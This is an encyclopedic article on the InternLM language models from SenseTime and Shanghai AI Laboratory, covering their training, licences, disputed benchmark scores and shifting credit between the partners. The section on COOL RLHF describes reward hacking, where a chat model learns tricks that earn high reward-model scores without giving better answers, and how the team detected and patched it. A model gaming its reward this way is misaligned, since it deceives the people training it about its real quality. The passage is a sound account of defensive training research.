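# SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory: the InternLM open models

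## What is InternLM, and who built the first model?

InternLM (书生·浦语) is a series of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The Chinese company SenseTime and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory began the series in 2023 with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), Fudan University and, at first, Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Liu (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*, dates the first release to 7 June 2023. That model had 104 billion (104B) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its makers described it in a technical report, the InternLM Team's *InternLM* (2023), but did not publish its weights, the trained values of those parameters. The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models* noted at the time that the public had only documentation. Most of what outsiders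 know about how the partners built the model therefore comes from what the partners chose to disclose.

### The two organisations

SenseTime started in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor of information engineering at CUHK, founded it in October 2014 with the computer scientist Xu Li and others. The company became known for face recognition, and the US has sanctioned it over that business, alleging surveillance in Xinjiang, which SenseTime denies. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since December 2021. By 2023 it was turning towards generative AI and losing money. For the first half of that year, SenseTime (2023) reported revenue of 1.43 billion yuan and a net loss of 3.14 billion, with about a fifth of its business coming from generative AI. It sells its own models under the name SenseNova and a chatbot called SenseChat, both developed on SenseCore,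 its computing infrastructure.

The laboratory (上海人工智能实验室, also known as PJLab after its web domain) is younger, and the city created it. Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). In *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, on the recruitment site China University Jobs, it calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute" and gives its purpose as original work on AI theory and key technologies, with applications in industry, healthcare and education. It works with universities and companies, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform*. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, argues in *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* that such state-backed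 laboratories are frontrunners in advanced AI in China, whereas large technology companies drive the field in the United States. This contrast is a little too simple, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build leading models. Tang, SenseTime's co-founder, also spoke for the laboratory. The Chinese University of Hong Kong quoted him on "a new national research institution in AI centred in Shanghai".

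### Where the name comes from

The word "Intern" predates the language models by about a year and a half. In November 2021 the laboratory, SenseTime, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced INTERN, a method for training a general-purpose vision model. In *INTERN*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) wanted to replace the usual practice of training a separate model, on separately labelled images, for every new task. They compared the method to the progress of a real-life intern. The model begins as an "amateur", trained on a broad mass of images and text. It is then the starting point for several "experts", each trained on labelled data for one type of task, such as classifying images or locating objects in them. The last stage links the experts into a single "generalist", which engineers can adapt to a new task with few examples.

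The researchers tested this on 26 datasets. On the 20 image-classification datasets, their largest generalist model averaged 84.4% accuracy after adaptation on a tenth of the training data. OpenAI's CLIP, the best public model they compared it with, reached 82.9% using all the training data. When SenseTime (2021) announced the result, the head of its research arm, Wang Xiaogang, said SenseCore had supported the model.

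By 2022, transformers, the network design behind modern language models, were displacing older convolutional networks, which scan an image through small fixed windows. In *InternImage*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a convolutional network whose nine sampling points shift with the image's content, so it can draw on distant parts of the picture. They scaled it past one billion parameters and reached 89.6% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, close to the best transformers. The researchers worked at the laboratory, SenseTime, CUHK, Tsinghua University and Nanjing University.

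In March 2023 SenseTime (2023) released Intern 2.5 as open source. The model had 3 billion parameters, used a large version of InternImage as its visual core and scored 90.1% on ImageNet. Ma (2023), in *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom*, named five joint developers: SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong. SenseTime also counted Tsinghua among the institutions behind the original launch in November 2021, but neither the paper nor the company's own announcement from that month lists Tsinghua as a partner.

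Three months after Intern 2.5, the partners used the name for a language model. The team explains in *InternLM* that "Intern" had by then come to mean a series of foundation models, large models that can serve as a basis for many uses.

### How the partners trained the 104B model

The laboratory and SenseTime developed the model "with equal contribution", as quoted in Language Log's *InternLM*, in collaboration with the three universities. They trained it on 1.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three quarters of the text came from the web.

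| Source of text | Share | Tokens (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 75.1% | 1,205 |
| Code | 7.6% | 122 |
| Encyclopedias | 4.9% | 78 |
| Books | 4.5% | 73 |
| Research papers | 3.3% | 53 |
| Other | 4.6% | 74 |

The team names no websites and doesn't say how much of the data is Chinese and how much is English, an important detail for a model aimed at both. It describes the cleaning more fully. Software first sorted the documents by language, and a set of rules then removed irrelevant or poor material. Next, a small language model trained on a "gold-standard" collection picked out the high-quality documents. Finally, the team deleted near-identical documents and repeated paragraphs, because it had found that such repetition hurt performance.

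The network is a transformer modeled on OpenAI's GPT series, and it predicts the next token from the text so far. It has 82 layers and a width of 10,240, so it represents each token as a list of 10,240 numbers. By a common rule of thumb (12 × layers × width squared), those dimensions account for about 103 billion of its 104 billion parameters, and its vocabulary of some 65,500 tokens accounts for most of the rest. The team cites research which found that training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and says it chose 104 billion so that it could train on 1.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 per parameter, in a reasonable time.

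A model of this size does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. The team therefore built Uniscale-LLM, a system that divides the work in several ways at once. Groups of GPUs process different batches of text in parallel. Within a group, some GPUs share the calculations for a single layer, while others hold different layers and pass results along. A further technique spreads the extra data that training requires across GPUs. These are all standard methods from earlier work. Training runs last for weeks, so protection against breakdowns matters as much as speed. The system saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, every hour or every few hours without halting the run. If a machine fails, or the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, training restarts from the last checkpoint.

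The team gives a speed for this system: 203.6 tokens per GPU per second on 1,024 GPUs. It does not give the length of the training run, but the speed allows an estimate:

1,600,000,000,000 tokens ÷ (203.6 × 1,024 tokens per second) ≈ 7.7 million seconds ≈ 89 days

This assumes 1,024 GPUs from start to finish, with no time lost to failures or repeated work. The team reports that training speed rises almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 2,048, and on that many the same job would take about 45 days. With 1,024 GPUs, pretraining must have begun by early March 2023 to meet the June release, or somewhat earlier to leave time for the later stages of training. SenseTime could spare the hardware. In August 2023 it said it had invested around 10,000 GPUs in language-model research, including work on other models.

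The team presents dividing pretraining into phases as its own contribution. Each phase had a goal, which the team pursued by adjusting the proportions of different kinds of text and settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. The peak learning rate was between 0.00004 and 0.0002, and the rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of each phase. The team then measured progress on datasets chosen for that phase's goal. If the results were poor, it could continue from the end of the phase with a different mixture of text instead of starting over. It also made sure that changing the mixture never caused the model to train on the same text twice.

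Training in phases is appealing when a full run takes months on a thousand GPUs, but it is unclear whether it produced a better model. The team does not disclose how many phases there were, what data mixture each one used or whether any of them fell short, and it does not compare the model with one trained in a single phase on the same text.

### Alignment and safety tests

Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue a text and may well respond to a question with more questions. To get a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation, the team trained the 104B model further in three stages modelled on InstructGPT, a procedure OpenAI published in 2022.

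The first was supervised fine-tuning. The team collected about 5 million prompts with responses, both single exchanges and longer conversations, and trained the model to imitate the responses. The team widened the range of examples with self-instruct, a technique in which a language model generates new instructions and answers.

The team then trained a reward model, a second network that scores responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The team gathered prompts from online conversations and wrote additional toxic prompts itself. Human annotators and language models both supplied responses, and the team labelled which ones were preferable. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score.

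The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The team writes that RLHF helped to reduce toxic output but gives no measurement.

The team reports two safety tests. One is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods as answers, with responses judged by a version of GPT-3 trained for the purpose. InternLM's share of truthful answers was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for LLaMA-65B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, and 0.28 for GPT-3. More than a third of InternLM's answers were therefore not judged truthful, and the team concedes that misleading responses are "currently inevitable". The team also claims a lead on informativeness, at 0.68 compared with 0.53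 for LLaMA-65B. That comparison is less reliable because the team took the other models' figures from Meta's paper and does not make clear that they measure the same thing as its own.

The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures bias. It pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that contradicts it, and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. A higher score means more bias, and 50 would mean no overall preference. The average scores were close, at 65.4 for InternLM, 66.6 for LLaMA-65B and 67.2 for GPT-3. The gaps were larger in some categories. InternLM showed much less bias than LLaMA-65B on gender (60.3 against 70.6) and sexual orientation (70.2 against 81.0), but much more on disability (78.3 against 66.7).

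This is thin evidence about safety. Both tests are in English, although the team recommends the model mainly for building Chinese applications. Neither tests how the model responds to requests for help with a crime, or whether a determined user can get around its training. The team also does not make clear whether it tested the base model or the chat model, so the scores cannot show how much the three stages of alignment achieved. The team calls such benchmarks "just a small piece of the larger issue". The laboratory has since gone much further, publishing a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the framework as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most advanced systems.

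The team was franker about the model's ability than SenseTime's publicity was. The model matched or beat ChatGPT on several exams, but *InternLM* acknowledges "a significant gap from GPT-4", OpenAI's best model in 2023. The paper attributes part of the gap to the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. InternLM's was 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, while GPT-4's was 32,000. InternLM therefore fell behind on very long articles and long conversations, and it was also weaker at complex reasoning and mathematics.

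The partners soon addressed the context window problem with InternLM2, released in January 2024, which could take in up to 300,000 Chinese characters, Liu reported. In February 2026 the laboratory released a larger model, Intern-S1-Pro, which has one trillion parameters and is designed for scientific work, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The network is divided into 512 "experts" and activates eight at a time, so it uses only about 22 billion parameters at once, roughly a fifth of the number in the 2023 model.

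## Which models were released openly, and what was kept back?

The partners kept the 104B model private but released smaller ones openly. The first had 7 billion parameters and came out in July 2023, a month after they announced the 104B model. The project team, which publishes as InternLM, gives the later history in its release notes and model cards, the pages that document each model.

| Model | Released | Sizes | Published weights | Terms for the weights |
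|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | July 2023 | 7B | Base and chat models | Free for research; free for companies, on application |
| InternLM | 20 September 2023 | 20B | Base and chat models | Same |
| InternLM2 | 17 January 2024 (7B and 20B); 31 January 2024 (1.8B) | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | Four versions each of the 7B and 20B models; base and chat versions of the 1.8B | Same |
| InternLM2.5 | 2024 | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | Base and chat models | Same |
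| InternLM3 | January 2025 | 8B | Chat model | Apache 2.0 |

### Licences, data and tools

Anyone can download these weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For every model from the first 7B chat model through InternLM2.5, the team released the code under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software, but set separate terms for the weights. Researchers could use the weights freely. Companies did not have to pay either, but they had to fill in a form to apply for a commercial licence. In principle, the form let the team turn a company away, or at least keep track of who was building on its models.

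At first, a company could reasonably have believed that it needed no permission to use the 7B base model, because the model's page carried an Apache 2.0 label. InternLM removed the label on 14 August 2023 in a one-line edit, *Update License* (2023). It dropped the permission requirement with InternLM3, releasing both code and weights under Apache 2.0.

The partners were much less open with their training data. SenseTime reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023* (2023), a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, that the partners had opened "parts" of the 7B model's training data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models*, the series' page on Hugging Face, lists ten datasets, including collections for mathematical proof and for repairing software, but none is the text used to train the base models. Without that text, outsiders can run and adapt the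 models but cannot retrain them from scratch.

The laboratory has also released tools that work with other developers' models. XTuner fine-tunes models, LMDeploy compresses and runs them, and OpenCompass tests them. The team also built InternEvo, a framework that spreads training across thousands of GPUs. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *InternLM2 Technical Report* that InternEvo used 53% of the chips' theoretical speed when training a 7B model on 1,024 GPUs, compared with about 36% for DeepSpeed, a widely used alternative.

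### The withheld models and their scores

The partners held back the 104B-parameter model of June 2023 and its 123B successor, which SenseTime finished training that August. In a filing, SenseTime ranked the successor second in the world across 51 benchmarks and listed the models that the partners had opened or would soon open, the largest of which was 20B. The partners do not seem to have released either of the larger models since. SenseTime used both for its SenseChat product, which gave it a commercial reason to keep them private.

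The lack of weights matters because the makers published two conflicting sets of scores for the 104B model. *InternLM*, the June 2023 technical report, contains the first set, and SenseTime's August filing contains the second.

| Test | 104B model, June | 104B model, August | ChatGPT, June | ChatGPT, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 67.2 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | 49.2 | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
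| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 62.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| RACE, high school (English reading) | 88.9 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 52.7 | not given | 78.2 |
| CMRC (Chinese reading) | 56.0 | 40.0 | not given | 40.1 |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 27.6 | 29.6 | not given | 27.0 |

The 104B model clearly beats ChatGPT on AGIEval, C-Eval and RACE in the June figures, but in the August figures it leads on only one of these three, C-Eval, and by two points instead of eight. In the same filing, SenseTime claimed that the 104B model was the first base model from China to beat GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT at the time. The company's own table does not support this, since the 104B model is ahead of ChatGPT on only 7 of the 20 tests: C-Eval, NaturalQuestions, LAMBADA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, StrategyQA and PIQA. The claim fits the 123B model much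 better, which leads on 19 of the 20.

Different test settings probably account for part of the gap. In June the team ran most tests itself and took ChatGPT's scores from published papers. SenseTime probably used OpenCompass in August, since its ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores are identical to the OpenCompass scores InternLM later published on all four tests the two tables share. The C-Eval questions may also have changed. The June score came from the benchmark's official server, but SenseTime may have used a separate validation set, since its score for Meta's Llama 2 70B matches the one on the InternLM 20B model card, which used that set. The June report is also inconsistent about whether the model saw five worked examples before each C-Eval question or none.

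But new settings should have affected ChatGPT's scores too, and those hardly changed. ChatGPT lost 3 points on AGIEval while the 104B model lost 12, and on RACE it lost 1 point while the 104B model lost almost 10.

The two documents appear to report results for different versions of the model. In June the team wrote that it had fine-tuned all models to follow instructions for tests that require a written answer. In August SenseTime described the 104B model as a base model, and its scores fit that description. Llama 2 70B, also a base model, beats ChatGPT on six of the seven tests that the 104B model wins. Several of these tests, such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag, measure how well a model finds the most plausible continuation of a text, which is what a base model learns to predict.

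The open 7B model offers a partial check, because InternLM tested its base and chat versions with the same software. Fine-tuning raised the score on RACE from 57.4 to 76.3 and on AGIEval from 37.6 to 42.5. It made almost no difference on MMLU (51.0 before and 50.8 after) or C-Eval (53.4 and 53.2). If the 104B model behaved similarly, fine-tuning could explain the gap on RACE and some of the gap on AGIEval, but not the eight-point gap on C-Eval. That gap may come from the change of questions, or even from a copying error, as 54.4 is exactly the score the team reported for ChatGPT in June. Settling this would require the 104B model's weights, whereas anyone can download the 7B model and rerun its tests.

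### What the team disclosed about InternLM2

The partners were far more open about InternLM2 than about the 104B model. Cai and colleagues give the language mix that the 2023 report left out. Excluding code, the training text was about 13.5 terabytes, 73% English and 27% Chinese. Web pages made up 86% of it, and books, papers and patents the rest.

The team also describes how it cleaned the web pages, most of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The first steps resembled those for the 104B model: sorting by language, filtering by rules and removing near-duplicates. A safety filter then blocked about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words, and the team used two classifiers to find toxic and pornographic text that the filter had missed. Finally, people labeled samples for advertising and fluency, and the team trained two more classifiers on those labels to remove poor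 writing.

Long documents needed an extra check because a file may consist of unrelated pieces joined together. The team measured whether the earlier part of a text made the later part easier to predict, and discarded texts where it made prediction harder.

Pretraining used between 2.0 and 2.6 trillion tokens, depending on the model. For about 90% of the training steps, passages were up to 4,096 tokens long. For another 9%, half of the data came in passages of up to 32,000 tokens, so that the model learned to handle long texts. The last 1% used 24 billion tokens of selected material, mostly on science and mathematics.

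That small final phase raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.0 to 70.8. The team's own figures suggest that some of the gain came from practice on the same kind of question. GSM8K has a training set, which developers may use, and a test set reserved for evaluation. Before the final phase, the model's prediction error was about equal on the two, at 1.75 and 1.73. Afterwards it was 1.14 on the training set and 1.48 on the test set, so the selected material very likely included the training questions. There is no sign that it included the test questions, since the model's error was about the same (1.46) on similar new problems that GPT-4 had written.

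Outsiders can study such changes because the team released the 7B and 20B base models from before and after the final phase of pretraining, and the chat models from before and after RLHF. The table compares the 20B chat model before and after RLHF.

| Test of the 20B chat model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| AlpacaEval (English answers, % of comparisons won) | 8.0 | 21.8 |
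| CompassArena (Chinese answers, % of comparisons won) | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (Chinese answers, out of 10) | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions, % correct) | 48.7 | 42.2 |

RLHF left InternLM2's knowledge unchanged, but the AI models that act as judges in AlpacaEval, CompassArena and AlignBench rated its answers much more highly afterwards. It also made the model worse at following exact instructions, such as writing only in lower case or including a given keyword. Cai and colleagues do not discuss this decline. When they describe how well InternLM2 follows instructions, they cite the higher scores from before RLHF.

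### How COOL RLHF works

The team called its version of RLHF "conditional online RLHF", or COOL RLHF. It addresses two known problems. The first is that human preferences conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about a dangerous chemical may also be the most harmful. The second is reward hacking, in which the chat model learns to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers.

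Cai and colleagues trained a single reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers, whereas Meta trained separate reward models for Llama 2 to deal with conflicting preferences. Before the InternLM reward model scores an answer, software adds a written instruction for that kind of task, so the model can apply one standard to a poem and another to a mathematical proof. The chat model does not receive these instructions.

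For each pair, the difference between the reward model's two scores determines P, the probability it assigns to the answer that people preferred:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of preferred answer − score of other answer))

Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model was. The usual loss is −ln P. The team multiplied it by an extra factor that shrinks when the model is already right:

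loss = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − 0.5))² × ln P

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.2 points above the other, P is about 0.9 and the factor is (1 − 2 × 0.4)², or 0.04. The table compares this easy pair with a close call and a pair that the model gets wrong.

| P | Usual loss | Extra factor | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 (close) | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.327 |
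| 0.3 (wrong) | 1.204 | 1 | 1.204 |

The extra factor makes the wrong pair count almost 290 times as much as the easy one, up from about 11 times with the usual loss, so difficult pairs still influence training even among thousands of easy ones. A further penalty keeps all scores between −5 and 5, so the team doesn't have to adjust the later training for each new reward model.

The "online" part of the method addresses reward hacking. The team ran reinforcement learning three times and updated the reward model between rounds. After each round, it looked for tricks the chat model had learned and built pairs of early and late answers that showed them. The team reports that 20 to 100 pairs per trick were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding it. Meanwhile, professional annotators compared answers from different stages of training to improve the reward model more generally. This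 took longer, so each round used only the labels that were ready when it began.

To test the written instructions, the team trained a 7B reward model with and without them and measured how often each version's choice matched the human choice.

| Type of preference data | Without instructions (%) | With instructions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation, first set | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.8 |
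| Helpful conversation, second set | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.5 |
| Harmless conversation | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.7 |
| Summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.1 |
| Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.1 |

The instructions helped everywhere, but they helped least with harmlessness, even though the team had justified them by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. That conflict does appear in UltraRM, another developer's reward model, which matched people's choices on 75% of the pairs in the first helpfulness set but only 37% of the harmlessness pairs. InternLM2's reward model handled both fairly well even without instructions. The main benefit of the instructions seems to be that one model can score very different kinds of writing. The experiment did not cover the repeated rounds, so the only support for those is the team's account of its own experience.

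### The series since InternLM3

InternLM trained InternLM3, a small model, on only 4 trillion tokens, which it estimates cut the training cost by more than 75% compared with similar models. The laboratory has since built much larger models for scientific work, which take in images as well as text. In 2025 it published the 241-billion-parameter Intern-S1 and a 9B version, Intern-S1-mini, both on Hugging Face. The trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro followed in 2026. It is almost ten times the size of the model that the partners withheld in 2023, and Shanghai's city government announced it as open source.

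The laboratory built Intern-S1-Pro from Intern-S1 instead of training it from scratch. The Intern-S1-Pro Team's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that the developers gave Intern-S1 four times as many experts, then trained the result on another 6 trillion tokens. They sorted the experts into eight groups, one for each device in a set of eight, and made the model use one expert from each group for every token, so that every device does the same amount of work. The model is four times the size of Intern-S1, but training efficiency fell by only about 20%.

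Intern-S1-Pro's best results are in specialised science. On SciReasoner, a collection of 149 tasks in fields such as chemistry and medicine, it scored 55.5, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 13.6. The gap probably reflects training on similar tasks more than a general advantage in reasoning, since the team had trained the model on more than 100 kinds of specialised scientific task. The team also ran SciReasoner with extended reasoning switched off, which may have held the other two models back. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, Intern-S1-Pro scored 93.1, well above Intern-S1's 86.0 but behind Gemini 3 Pro's 95.0 and GPT-5.2's 100.

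## How was credit divided between SenseTime and the laboratory?

SenseTime and the laboratory at first formally shared equal credit. By January 2025 the laboratory was presenting InternLM as its own work, while SenseTime was promoting SenseNova and had largely stopped mentioning InternLM.

### How the credit line changed

The table shows the wording for each release. The InternLM3 entry comes from *上海人工智能实验室:书生·浦语大模型升级*, a Chinese blog post that summarises the laboratory's announcement and copies the model card.

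| Date | Document | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Project repository (104B model) | The laboratory and SenseTime, "with equal contribution", in collaboration with CUHK, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| September 2023 | Model card in English (20B model) | The laboratory, "in collaboration with" SenseTime, CUHK and Fudan |
| January 2024 | News report (InternLM2) | SenseTime and the laboratory, together with CUHK and Fudan |
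| March 2024 | Technical report (InternLM2) | The laboratory, SenseTime, CUHK and Fudan, in a plain list |
| January 2025 | Announcement and model card (InternLM3) | The laboratory |
| 2026 | Hugging Face page (all Intern models) | The laboratory |

The June 2023 technical report, *InternLM*, lists no individual authors. Its title page puts the laboratory and SenseTime side by side, each with an asterisk, above the three universities. The phrase "with equal contribution" appears in repository text copied in a Language Log post, also titled *InternLM*. The team doesn't explain in either place whether the two contributed equal staff, money, computing power or something else.

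SenseTime was probably not demoted in September 2023, although the English text of that month's card, *InternLM*, lists it as one of three collaborators, where it had earlier been an equal partner. The Chinese text on the same card still has the laboratory and SenseTime releasing the model together, with CUHK and Fudan as their partners. Liu described InternLM2 in much the same way four months later. The real change in September was the removal of Shanghai Jiao Tong University from the text in both languages. The team gives no reason. The university still had ties with SenseTime, whose *Annual Report 2023* lists it among the company's generative AI customers.

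The laboratory had more control over the open models than the shared credit implies. The September card gives a laboratory email address for questions about licences and collaboration. Liu reported that the laboratory authorised commercial use of both InternLM2 and its predecessor, and SenseTime had no visible part in granting that permission.

The InternLM2 report of March 2024 names 100 people, but Cai and colleagues do not say who worked for which of the four institutions. The order of the names hardly helps, since it is almost entirely alphabetical until the last three, Qiu Xipeng, Qiao Yu and Lin Dahua, who appear where senior researchers are usually listed in this field. Sorting the names by employer would be hard. Lin, for example, spoke to Liu as a leading scientist at the laboratory, yet SenseTime's *Annual Report 2024* lists him as an executive director. The team also studied six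 months of records from "our GPU datacenter" without saying whose datacentre it was. The only contact address is the laboratory's.

SenseTime's name disappeared between March 2024 and January 2025, so the change came with either InternLM2.5 or InternLM3. The InternLM3 announcement mentions only the laboratory, and the sample code includes an instruction telling the model that Shanghai AI Laboratory developed it. On its Hugging Face page, the laboratory now says it develops the "Intern-series large models", including InternLM. That description also covers the 2023 models, which the project originally credited to both SenseTime and the laboratory.

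None of this proves that SenseTime's employees stopped working on Intern models. Institutional credits reveal little about individuals, as the InternLM2 report shows, and a researcher with posts at both organisations could publish under either name.

### What SenseTime told investors in 2023

SenseTime emphasized its own role when it addressed shareholders. In its August 2023 filing, it called InternLM "our pretrained LLM" and said it had released the model with "a number of top domestic research institutions". It did not name the laboratory in this account. SenseTime was a full partner, so the description wasn't false, but an investor would hardly have guessed from it that a state-backed institute had an equal share in the model.

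Three days later, *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration* (Ma, 2023) did name the laboratory, as one of several institutions that had worked with SenseTime. It still presented InternLM as SenseTime's model and the laboratory as a helper, the reverse of the English text on the September card. SenseTime told investors in August that "we will soon open-source" the 20B model, but when the model appeared in September, the card's English text named the laboratory first.

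SenseTime's figure of around 10,000 GPUs for language-model research was about a third of the roughly 30,000 that SenseCore had at the time. The figure is hard to interpret because it covers work from the beginning of 2023, including the model behind the first SenseChat and the 123B version of InternLM. The 104B model can't have used most of those GPUs, since the team reported no more than 2,048 for its training system.

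It is also unclear who supplied the chips. SenseTime wrote that it had "collaborated with multiple top domestic research institutions, investing around 10,000 GPUs", which could mean its own hardware or a joint pool. Ma wrote that "they" had invested the GPUs, apparently meaning SenseTime and its partners. SenseTime's account implies that SenseCore supported the work, because it introduces InternLM as a milestone right after crediting SenseCore with speeding up the company's research. The technical report does not name the computing centre.

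SenseTime may have contributed training text too. It described a data-cleaning operation with several hundred servers and thousands of GPUs, which by August was producing about 2 trillion high-quality tokens a month. At that rate, it could have produced as many tokens as the 104B model's entire training set in less than a month. But SenseTime did not say when the operation reached that rate or how much of its output went into InternLM.

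SenseTime's gains from the project are much clearer. It had launched SenseChat 1.0 in April 2023 on an earlier language model, which it described as having hundreds of billions of parameters. In early July, it launched SenseChat 2.0 on the 104B model, which the partners had announced a month earlier. The company planned to move to the 123B model with version 3.0 in September. SenseChat opened to the general public on 31 August, after the authorities approved it, so the partnership's largest models were central to SenseTime's plans just as the company was gaining a mass market.

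SenseTime developed a lightweight model from InternLM and worked with two leading mobile chip makers to run it directly on a phone. It was also developing new features with several smartphone manufacturers.

These uses show that SenseTime could put the withheld models into products, but not that it owned them. The partners do not appear to have disclosed who owned the weights, who paid for the training or how they divided the work. It is also unclear whether the laboratory could use the large models as freely as SenseTime did, or whether it received anything in return for SenseChat's use of them.

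### From InternLM to SenseNova

In August 2023 SenseTime already described its language models as part of SenseNova, but it singled out InternLM as "a key milestone". The chairman's statement in its 2023 annual report mentions InternLM only once, in an entry for February 2024, where SenseTime writes that "we also open-sourced" the 7B and 20B base models of InternLM2. The sentence does not mention the laboratory, which was authorising companies to use those models.

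The same statement credits SenseNova with being the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-3.5-turbo, an achievement SenseTime had previously claimed for InternLM. The two claims may well refer to the same technology. SenseTime dates SenseNova 2.0 and 3.0 to July and August 2023, the months in which it put the 104B model into SenseChat and finished training the 123B one. If the models were the same, SenseTime had moved the credit from InternLM, a name it shared with the laboratory, to SenseNova, which it alone owned.

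SenseTime had commercial reasons to prefer its own brand, SenseNova. It could sell SenseNova to banks and phone makers, whereas anyone could download the open InternLM models for free. SenseNova was one of the first eight large models to register under China's rules for public generative AI services. Generative AI grew from 10% of SenseTime's revenue in 2022 to 35% in 2023 and 64% in 2024.

A year later the chairman's statement no longer mentioned InternLM. SenseTime names V3 and R1, from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, as examples of the outside open models it runs for customers. The laboratory appears only indirectly. SenseTime advertises that SenseNova 5.5 ranked first on the multimodal leaderboard of OpenCompass, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but doesn't mention there that OpenCompass is one of the laboratory's tools. A test run by a former co-developer is less independent than an investor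 might assume, though this doesn't make the ranking wrong.

SenseTime and the laboratory also have overlapping claims to OpenGVLab, a group of open-source vision projects. SenseTime's 2023 report includes OpenGVLab among the libraries the company launched. On Hugging Face, however, the OpenGVLab account publishes InternVL, a series of models for images and text that the laboratory counts as its own.

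### SenseTime's own open models

From late 2025 SenseTime built up a range of open models under the SenseNova name. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* describes several:

- SenseNova-SI, released in November 2025, judges how objects relate to one another in space.
- NEO, from December, is a design for models that process text and images together from the start.
- Kairos-SenseNova, also from December, is a "world model" for robots, which predicts how a scene will change. SenseTime developed it with companies from its wider group.
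- SenseNova-MARS, from January 2026, combines reasoning about images with online search.

The company's review of its model research that year mentions neither InternLM nor the laboratory.

In August 2026 SenseTime published SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an 8B model that interprets and generates images, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026). Its successor, U1.6, came out in November and can check an image it has generated and correct garbled text. SenseTime published the weights and was already using the Lite version in its office assistant and camera app, according to TMTPost's *商汤发布并开源SenseNova U1.6，Lite版已接入多款产品*.

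U1 Pro, which is for professional users, produces images at up to 8K resolution, twice the 4K of U1.5 Lite. SenseTime offers it through its Raccoon app and a developer interface, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026). This resembles 2023, when the public could download small models while SenseTime put the large ones into its chatbot, except that SenseTime now publishes the small models itself.

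U1.5 Lite probably doesn't build on the laboratory's InternVL. *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the preview version works without a separate vision encoder, the component that converts a picture into a form a language model can use. InternVL relies on such an encoder, so it would be an awkward starting point for U1.5 Lite.

SenseNova-SI is more likely to be based on an InternVL model. Developers often compare an adapted model with the one they started from, and a chart in SenseTime (2026) gives the latest version of SenseNova-SI a score of 65.2, against 49.0 for InternVL3.5-8B and 45.7 for InternVL3-8B. But the chart does not label any model as the base, and it also includes models that are only competitors, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Even a confirmed link would be weak evidence of cooperation, because any company can download InternVL.

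### Planned split or gradual separation?

The partners may have always intended the laboratory to publish research and SenseTime to sell products. The events of 2023 fit this well. By September the laboratory was handling licences for the small open models and SenseTime had built its chatbot on a large closed model, but the two organisations still shared the credit. SenseTime described both the open models and the chatbot to investors in the same filing, which suggests that it saw no conflict between them.

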